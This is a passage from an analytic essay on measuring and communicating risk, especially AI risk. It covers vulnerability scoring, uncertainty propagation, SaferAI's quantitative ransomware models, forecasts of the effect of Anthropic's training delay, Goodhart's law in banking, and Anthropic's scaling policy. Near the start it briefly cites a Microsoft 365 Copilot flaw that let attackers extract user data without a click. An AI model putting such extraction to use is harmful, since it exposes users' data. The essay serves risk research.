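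AI products get such scores too. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, that let attackers extract a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, and the national database scored it 7.5.

Changing the scoring method can also shift every score at once. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that the same 113 flaws averaged 6.37 under version 2 of CVSS and 7.55 under version 3, a rise from Medium to High. Anyone who compared averages across the two versions might have wrongly concluded that software was becoming more dangerous.

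Rival scoring systems diverge even further. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the systems measure different things. CVSS rates severity, while another system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The paper criticizes the latter because fewer than 20% of the flaws later confirmed as exploited had received a probability above 50% beforehand. This could happen even if the probabilities were accurate. If thousands of flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, most of the exploited ones will have had a forecast of 2%. A better test is calibration, meaning whether about 2% of the flaws with a 2% forecast are later exploited.

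Raters of AI systems can agree fairly well on questions about documented facts. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a detailed rubric to rate 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one level 96.7% of the time. Two people guessing at random on this four-level scale would match 25% of the time and come within one level 62.5% of the time, so both results are clearly better than chance, but the second is less impressive than it looks. The assessors disagreed mostly about documented controls for which they could find no evidence of enforcement.

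Judgments about harm to people are harder. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health on eight scales. The psychiatrists had trained together for 90 minutes and used the same rubric. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Some of the largest disagreements were over answers about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations.

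Psychiatrists rated how well a chatbot made clear the limits of what it could do. The most lenient psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the strictest wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the most lenient was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but would not settle which standard is right.

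The psychiatrists also rated how likely an answer was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and the two ratings correlated at 0.914. A risk matrix built from these ratings would appear to combine two judgments when the raters had mostly made one. The study has only three raters, and its reliability figures may exaggerate how much they disagreed. Scores were typically about half a point from the group's average on a five-point scale, and if most of the chatbot answers were of similar quality, even small disagreements would produce low reliability.

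### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and a team gives each a 10% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But the team thinks each estimate could be off by a factor of 3 either way, so each true figure could be from about 3% to 30%.

The uncertainty in the result depends on whether the errors are related. If all five estimates are three times too low, the result is 3⁵ = 243 times too low. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error then grows with the square root of the number of estimates, so the overall factor is 3^√5, or about 12.

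| Relation between the errors | Combined factor | Range around 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 70 | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 1,400 |
| All move together | 243 | 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410 |

Errors in the five estimates are likely to be correlated when one person makes all of them, or when the estimates rest on the same assumption, such as a steady pace of AI progress. A team that reports only "0.001%" leaves out how uncertain that figure is.

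The single figure may also be too low on average. If the 10% for each step is a median, and the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with 90% of them within a factor of 3, the average for each step is about 12.5%. If the errors are also independent, the average for the whole chain is 1.25⁵ (about three) times the product of the medians. A team that calculates expected harm from 1 in 100,000 would therefore understate it by a factor of about three, even if its estimates were honest and unbiased.

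### In defense of simple scores

Managers keep using matrices partly because they are quick and cheap. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and help a workshop get results on time. He concedes that they can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and "strongly recommended" three of them to AI developers. One was the risk matrix, which they recommended because it allows companies to compare risks and set priorities. They also advised against relying on any single technique.

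A crude matrix may rank risks well enough for that purpose. If likelihood and severity are unrelated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the simple matrix above would give two randomly chosen risks the same grade 37.5% of the time, the right order about 58% of the time, and the wrong order only about 5% of the time. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly compare fewer than 10% of pairs, but he counted only comparisons that are correct and unambiguous. In the simple matrix, a user can be certain of the order only when one risk is high and the other low, which happens 12.5% of the time.

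The 5% figure does not hold when severe risks are rarer than mild ones, as C and D showed. Cox points out that hardly anyone has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. An AI developer can reasonably use a matrix to choose which of forty dangers to study first, since the team can correct a mistake later, but a matrix is a poor way to decide that the chance of a catastrophe is acceptable.

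Making the categories coarser does not solve the problem. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 avoided false precision only by collecting very little information.

### Ranges and separate statements of confidence

The most direct remedy is to report a range. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with ranges of measured amounts and full probability distributions. This avoids arithmetic on ranks and shows how uncertainty grows from step to step. But the approach takes more time and skill, and someone still has to choose the ranges. Lohn adds that using a distribution means assuming a shape, such as a bell curve, that analysts can rarely justify.

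Readers can also mistake what a range covers. Saeri and colleagues give their 21.5% figure for dangerous AI capabilities a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not account for the possibility that all such experts overestimate the risk or misread the question. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period. The tournaments used a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, a policymaker would be wrong to treat 16.9% as the lowest reasonable estimate of catastrophic risk.

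The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates how likely something is separately from its confidence in the finding. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" means at least 66%. The panel rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A team at an AI company could similarly write that a model is unlikely to help with a cyberattack, but that the team has low confidence in this finding because it tested the model for only two days.

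This approach also has drawbacks. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when the definitions were available. The panel also normally reserves its likelihood terms for findings in which its authors have high confidence. If AI developers did the same, they might give no probability for the catastrophes that matter most. That would be honest, but it would be little help to a manager deciding on a release.

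In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller notation called NUSAP. It attaches five things to every important number, whose initials form the name: the numeral, its unit, its spread, an overall assessment of its reliability, and its pedigree, which describes how people produced it. Suppose an engineer and an AI researcher both estimate a 2% chance of failure per year, give or take a factor of 3. The numeral, unit and spread are identical, but the engineer's figure may come from field data on a thousand pumps and the researcher's from an educated guess. In the original pedigree scheme, field data earn 3 points out of 4 for the quality of the inputs and educated guesses earn 1, with further points for theory, acceptance by peers and consensus among colleagues.

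The pedigree gives readers information that a range cannot. However, assessors have to assign its scores and may disagree about them. The scores are also ordinal, so averaging them into a single grade would reintroduce the false precision that the notation was meant to prevent.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's brief goes further and supplements probability with two other measures, belief and plausibility. An expert divides a total of 1 among the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share assigned to the evidence for a catastrophe, and plausibility is belief plus ignorance.

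Lohn gives an example in which two experts say they are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. Suppose first that both regard the rest of their confidence as evidence that it will not occur. The support they share for a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the support they share for no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They contradict each other in the remaining cases, which total (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29.

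An analyst then has to decide what to do with the contradiction. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042.

Suppose instead that the experts have no evidence against a catastrophe and assign their remaining weight to "don't know". A catastrophe then has no support only if both experts don't know, and that case has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, and Plausibility is 1.

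| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

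The same two statements can therefore yield a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on assumptions the experts never stated. Lohn acknowledges this is an important shortcoming. Part of the remedy is to ask the experts how strong they think the evidence is on each side instead of guessing. Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources, which is doubtful for people who have read the same papers about AI. For such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. With 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between the two experts' individual values of 0.045 and 0.06.

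The method's main strength is that it can show where people disagree. Lohn considers a group of skeptics who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group who put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the skeptics think they have strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group thinks almost everything is unknown. They would then agree about the evidence in favor and should argue about the evidence against. Lohn does not think these particular groups agree about the evidence in favor, but nobody asked them the questions that would have shown whether they do.

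Lohn says the change is mainly meant to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy. Clearer communication isn't guaranteed either. An expert who knows almost nothing could honestly report a Plausibility of 0.997, which a newspaper could easily present as near certainty of disaster. Lohn expects that such numbers may "motivate more aggressive policy action", but in this case policymakers would be acting on a high number that reflects ignorance.

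### Whether a range can settle a dispute

A range can settle a dispute when all of it falls on one side of a limit. Suppose a company accepts a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000 from a release, and its staff agree that the risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 20,000. They can approve the release without agreeing on a single figure. A range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 would not settle the dispute unless the company had decided beforehand which end to compare with the limit.

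OpenAI treats uncertain cases as above the threshold, which amounts to using the upper end of the estimated range. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* describes a similar rule, under which an ambiguous control gets the lower of its possible scores. Rules like these let a team act without claiming to know more than it does.

People may then argue about where the range ends. In the five-step example, the middle estimate of 1 in 100,000 is well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. The upper end is just above the limit if the errors are independent, and 24 times the limit if they all move together. Two colleagues who agree on all five estimates could still disagree about the release because they disagree about how closely the errors are related, which is much harder to measure. Reporting only the middle estimate would end the argument sooner, but only by hiding the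 uncertainty that caused it.

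## Step-by-step quantitative models of AI risk

Publishing every estimate behind a risk score, with a range around each, is one way to show how uncertain the score is. SaferAI, whose evaluators graded the twelve companies' policies, has probably taken this idea furthest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for turning an AI model's test results into an estimate of yearly damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI's researchers favor numerical limits on risk, so they have a stake in the method's success, but they have published enough detail for others to find mistakes.

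### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The method starts with scenarios, each defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. The categories for cybersecurity gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team kept nine. In one, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, lock their files and demand a ransom. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for this scenario.

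In the second step, the team splits the risk into four factors: how many groups attack, how many attempts each makes per year, how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The team also splits each attempt into stages that must all succeed. In the ransomware scenario, nine stages can fail. If each had a 74% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, an attempt would succeed about 7% of the time.

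Finer steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a defense would help most. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that finer steps also narrow what each estimate covers. An expert estimating whether an attacker will get into a network can draw on everything they know about how that happens. If the question specifies one route, the estimate excludes the others.

In the third step, the team estimates the damage that attackers would do without AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder used the scenario's form of extortion, and that 29% of those broke in by the scenario's route. This leaves about ten groups. The 40% figure for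 extortion was the most usable one among sources that were hard to reconcile.

They estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways: 150 a year based on the time an attack takes, 350 based on records of past attacks, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to the first estimate. They put the damage from a successful attack at about $0.8 million, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. With a 6.4% chance of success, the total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

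Readers can challenge the estimate because its calculations are public. The figure of 350 attempts a year relies partly on records of how many victims each affiliate had. The team treated each affiliate in those records as one person and multiplied by ten to estimate a group's attempts, but elsewhere in the model an affiliate is the whole group. Under that definition, the records imply about 35 attempts a year. Separate records of convicted individuals fit the higher figure better.

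The team also compared the baseline with real payments. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this trade earned as much per person as the groups in the scenario, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the estimated $813 million that victims paid in 2024. With 35 attempts per group, the total would be about $110 million, so a figure closer to 200 attempts fits the real payments better. The comparison can't test the estimate of ten groups, because that number cancels out of the calculation.

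### Estimating what AI adds

Nobody has directly measured how much AI helps criminals, so the fourth step is to choose indicators that might predict it. The team chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people for finding them. The team linked each risk factor to one of the two, but some of these links are weak. For example, Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

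The fifth step is expert elicitation. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, they estimated what its value would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve a certain benchmark task and everything easier. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. After a discussion led by superforecasters, they estimated everything again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make.

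Some of the answers suggest that this work was too demanding. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of difficulty, which would mean that a far more capable AI makes no difference to that factor.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not simply accept the figures they are given. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for those three, before sending all twelve to one expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, and it doesn't show how well experts would notice honest mistakes that come with good reasons.

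For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model playing five security specialists with different backgrounds. The team compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimates of how much AI increases total damage could be more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues suspect that the AI's totals are too low, but nobody has the data to say whose estimates were closer.

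### Combining the estimates

The last step combines the estimates with a Bayesian network and a Monte Carlo simulation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that lead into it. Here, the chance of success at each step depends on the benchmark score, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds depends on the chances at each step. If an attacker needs every step, the network multiplies the probabilities. If either of two methods is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. With independent chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

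The simulation accounts for the ranges by picking a random value for each factor, choosing likely values more often, and multiplying the values to get one possible yearly loss. It repeats this 100,000 times and records how often each result occurs. Each round uses only one expert's estimates, so the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about everything stay together. This preserves some of the correlation between errors that can make a combined estimate so uncertain.

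The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario. The two right-hand columns use the AI's estimates. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets where the paper reports them.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
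| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4%–15%) | 4.4% (1.3%–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

When Murray and colleagues compared averages, they found that the AI of late 2025 increased both attackers' chance of success and the total damage in this scenario. The figures seem to show less success and only $1 million of added damage, but the two totals on the left are different kinds of number. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation with a few very large losses. Such losses raise the average but not the most common result. For example, if ten simulated results are $100 million five times, $300 million three times and $1.5 billion twice, the most common result is $100 million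 but the average is $440 million.

The width of the ranges is more informative. With the AI of late 2025, the 95th percentile for total damage is about 200 times the 5th. A company that accepted up to $500 million of damage a year from this kind of attack couldn't tell from this range whether it was within its limit. OpenAI has since graded a model Critical for cybersecurity, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the present, but its range also includes $500 million.

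Some results reflect the shape of the estimates more than anyone's view of the risk. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 reduced total damage in the simulation. This was partly because Claude's estimates allowed for the chance that the tools might hinder attackers. The team also noticed that Claude gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess goes up.

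The method calculates the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If a baseline runs from 1 to 100 groups, with 10 most likely, the average is 141 ÷ 6, or 23.5. If Claude then estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range from 6 to 20, the average is 74 ÷ 6, or about 12.3. The average falls by almost half even though the most likely number rises by 20%, because the highest estimate drops from 100 to 20.

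The totals also leave out things a developer would need to know before a release. The team assumed that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, so the figures do not measure the effect of a developer's safeguards. It also assumed that defenders do not improve. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and present them as a way to find out where experts disagree.

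### A broader and coarser alternative

Wisakanto and colleagues proposed another way to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI in 2025. Murray and colleagues, who compare it with their own method, explain that it begins with a systematic search for hazards, based on a model's capabilities, knowledge and access. The assessor then estimates the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

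If those probabilities were 50%, 10% and 1%, the result would be 1 in 2,000. The assessor would place the scenario in a wide band, perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, instead of reporting that figure. The assessor would then combine the band with a severity grade on a ten-level risk matrix. The bands avoid false precision, but a precaution that cut the risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 8,000 would leave this scenario in the same band.

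SaferAI's method is the better of the two proposals for choosing among defenses, because a security team can't tell from three broad probabilities which of nine steps AI has made easier. It is worse at finding new dangers, because its developers favored scenarios with precedents. Murray and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for unprecedented catastrophes. A broad search might find more of these catastrophes, though Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

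### Many small questions or one large one

When SaferAI presented its method on an online forum, a commenter named Fabien asked whether it was more accurate than describing a new AI model to experts and asking them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Fabien guessed asking directly would be more accurate, especially when experts know much more about the model than its benchmark scores. He thought nuclear engineers learn a lot from combining probabilities, but that people learn much less from multiplying attackers by attempts by damage.

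His main concern was that the method multiplies the factors as if they were independent. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defense and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these effects, at least roughly.

The team replied that narrow questions are easier for experts to reason about and for groups to agree on. It cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but noted that the findings might not apply to models like these. It also acknowledged not knowing whether errors in combining the answers cancel out the gain. The team added that a total risk estimate alone cannot show which factors the risk comes from.

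Fabien considered ease of agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, he argued, they must disagree with how the organizers combined the parts, and the method hides that disagreement. In the ransomware example, suppose two experts agree on every question the organizers asked. They accept all four baseline factors and expect a new AI model to double the chance of success, so the formula gives about $205 million in damage a year. One expert expects the higher profits to double the number of groups as well, which would raise the damage to $410 million. The other expects companies to improve their defenses until the damage is back to $102 million.

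This kind of agreement helps settle disputes, because a team that has to act can use the $205 million figure, but it is not evidence that the figure is right.

The team replied, reasonably, that experts who answer one large question may be imagining different attacks, so their disagreement may be partly a misunderstanding. Narrow questions can remove the misunderstanding and leave the real disagreement. Both sides could be right about different cases. Researchers could test this by putting the large question and the small ones to similar experts and comparing the answers with what happens. The team said it would like to use both approaches but had lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. It also said it was taking a much more qualitative approach to the risk of losing control of an AI system, so it does not plan to apply the method in the same way to every danger.

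### Which outputs anyone could check

These models give numbers, so later events could contradict them. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly records show no change, the model needs review.

Predictions of total damage are hard to test, because a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion is consistent with almost any year and no public records isolate losses from exactly this kind of attack. Predictions about individual factors are more promising. One of the cyber models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for companies that track attacks to see. Large technology companies might also notice changes in how often attackers succeed at particular steps. But AI models and criminals' habits change at the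 same time, so it would be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI ability.

Controlled experiments, in which researchers give a task to people with and without AI help and measure the difference, would be a cleaner test. The team hopes to publish its predictions before such studies report their results, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit them. When the team published the method, it had not compared any estimate of AI's effect with real incidents. The comparison with ransom payments tested part of the baseline, which does not include AI.

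### The value of a six-week delay

Forecasters also use quantitative models to judge what a safety measure achieves. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve alignment and protection against theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

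The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group modeled Anthropic's six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days that Anthropic waits.

A small effect is plausible, since the delay applied to one stage of training at one company and its competitors were close behind. But the ratio depends on assumptions about who is leading, how much research continues during the delay and how quickly Anthropic can catch up. The type of delay also matters. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development to a different proposal from Amodei, under which companies would wait before using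 each new model for AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37.

The estimated time gained from a 14-day wait is therefore far longer than that from a 42-day training delay. The two results are not directly comparable, because one concerns dangerous capabilities and the other superintelligence. The wait would also apply to every new model, which is probably why the total delay can exceed 14 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the total is not even longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

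Amodei had measured the delay by how far it set Anthropic back in a close race, while the forecasters' 2-to-3-day figure measured how much time everyone else gained. The same delay can be a very substantial setback for the company and still give everyone else very little extra time. Readers who had assumed that six weeks of waiting meant six more weeks to prepare had good reason to reconsider.

It is less clear that the figure affected anyone's recommendation. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Someone who believes this would have found the delay inadequate even if it had gained 30 days instead of 3. The figure also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, a count of days would not include that benefit.

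Gould and Bostock's result bears more directly on the argument because Amodei had named a target of an extra year or two before critical capabilities, which he wrote could greatly reduce the risk. 126 days is about a third of one year. If Gould and Bostock's model is roughly right, the waiting period alone can't reach that target, and the same conclusion would hold at 100 or 200 days.

Forecasters cannot check either estimate directly against events, because they will never see when the same capabilities would have arrived without the delay. They can still test the underlying assumptions, such as how much a better model speeds up AI research. Companies could measure this by giving some researchers the new model a few weeks before the others.

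## How scores change when decisions depend on them

A researcher loses nothing if their published estimate of ransomware damage is high, but a company may have to delay a release or stop development if its own tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. People who know how a score will affect them may produce it differently, which can make it less accurate even if no one lies.

### Reactivity and Goodhart's law

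Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behavior because someone is measuring them. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described it at American law schools in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Some schools moved students with low test scores into part-time programs, which *U.S. News* did not count at the time, so a school could raise its published average score while teaching the same students.

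Goodhart's law is the related claim that a statistic becomes less reliable once people use it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Relationships between the money supply and other economic quantities had looked stable but tended to break down when officials relied on them.

Reactivity can be useful, because a developer that strengthens its safeguards to get a better score also makes its model less dangerous, which is the purpose of the score. It is harmful when the score improves but the model remains just as dangerous.

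People have more reason to influence a score when more depends on it. This is a problem for using scores to settle disputes, because a score can end an argument only if a decision depends on it. The table uses invented figures to show the effect on accuracy, assuming that one model in five has actually crossed a threshold.

| | Nothing depends on the grade | Crossing would halt development |
|---|---|---|
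| Models over the threshold that assessors grade below it | 10% | 40% |
| Models under the threshold that assessors grade above it | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a "below" grade is wrong | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| Chance that an "above" grade is right | 69% | 88% |

When a company is under pressure to report a low risk grade, a low grade becomes less trustworthy and a high grade more trustworthy. A developer's finding that its model has crossed a threshold would then deserve more trust than a finding that the model fell just short. This reasoning assumes that a high grade can only hurt the company, but it may also help if customers or investors take it as proof that the model is powerful.

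### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The bank limited the portfolio partly through value at risk, the loss that a desk should exceed on only a small share of trading days. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row, and managers temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month the investment office that held the portfolio began using a new model, which cut the office's value at risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The office was then within its limit and could keep buying. Over the first three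 months of the year, the portfolio's face value roughly tripled to $157 billion.

Part of the reduction probably came from a mistake. The bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeler had intended. This made prices look half as volatile as they were. For example, if a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change divided by the average is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, but divided by the sum it is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2.

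In April the bank told investors that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Staff had been working on a new model since 2011 because they thought the old one overstated the risk, and the spreadsheet error was presumably accidental. But the new model came from the office whose risk it measured, and that office wanted it quickly because it was over its limit. People are also less likely to check a result they want. In early 2012, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the eventual loss. A risk manager in the office dismissed that result as "garbage".

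### Banks that set their own requirements

German loan records are better evidence of how common such distortion is, which one bank's disaster cannot show. They contain estimates of the same risk made with and without a motive to understate it.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under older rules, the capital requirement was the same for every loan in a broad category. From 2007, a reform called Basel II let large banks base the requirement on their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default, made with models that a supervisor had approved. A lower estimate meant a lower requirement. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

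*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this delay as a natural experiment. It looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year and compared the banks' estimates of the chance that the firm would default within a year. One bank's estimate helped set how much capital it had to hold, and the other's did not. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If a bank whose estimate did not affect its capital put a firm's chance of default at 1%, a bank whose estimate did would typically put it at 0.71% to 0.78%.

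These lower estimates, which determined how much capital the banks had to hold, were well below the actual default rates. The same banks' other estimates did not show this bias. Behn and colleagues calculate that with actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk even though the official estimates did not reflect it.

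The bias was also larger where banks had more to gain from it. It was largest at banks that were short of capital, at banks whose business was mostly lending, and for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate reduced the capital requirement most. Banks allowed to estimate more of the inputs themselves had a greater mismatch between capital and losses.

Underestimation was greatest in new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of the 2010 default rate by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. When an existing loan moved under the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, which does not fit the explanation that managers simply replaced estimates with lower ones. Behn and colleagues compare the reform's effect to Goodhart's law. The reform seems to have changed which loans banks made and what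 information they put into their models, and the models then performed worse.

They acknowledge that other explanations are possible and do not assess whether the reform did more harm than good. For AI developers, the most worrying detail is that supervisors had examined and approved every one of these models in advance, and this didn't stop the people who used them from getting the answers they wanted.

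### Anthropic's if-then rule

AI developers are in a similar position to these banks when their own test results determine which precautions they must take. Anthropic adopted such a rule in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, and committed the company to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but leaving ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because nobody yet knew what much more capable models would require.

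Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted the rule to do more than protect its own models. It hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that when a model crossed a threshold, companies and governments could agree that a danger had arrived. In effect, it expected to use the same score to settle decisions inside the company and to persuade people outside it.

The first part largely worked. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to avoid stronger safeguards. It let the company keep a model under ASL-2 only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good case that the model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon, though it had not shown that the risk was high. As with Astra at OpenAI,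 staff only had to agree that they could not rule out the danger.

The second part did not work. Anthropic admits that the levels it had set in advance turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not use them to show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the risk, but this gave other companies and governments little reason to do the same.

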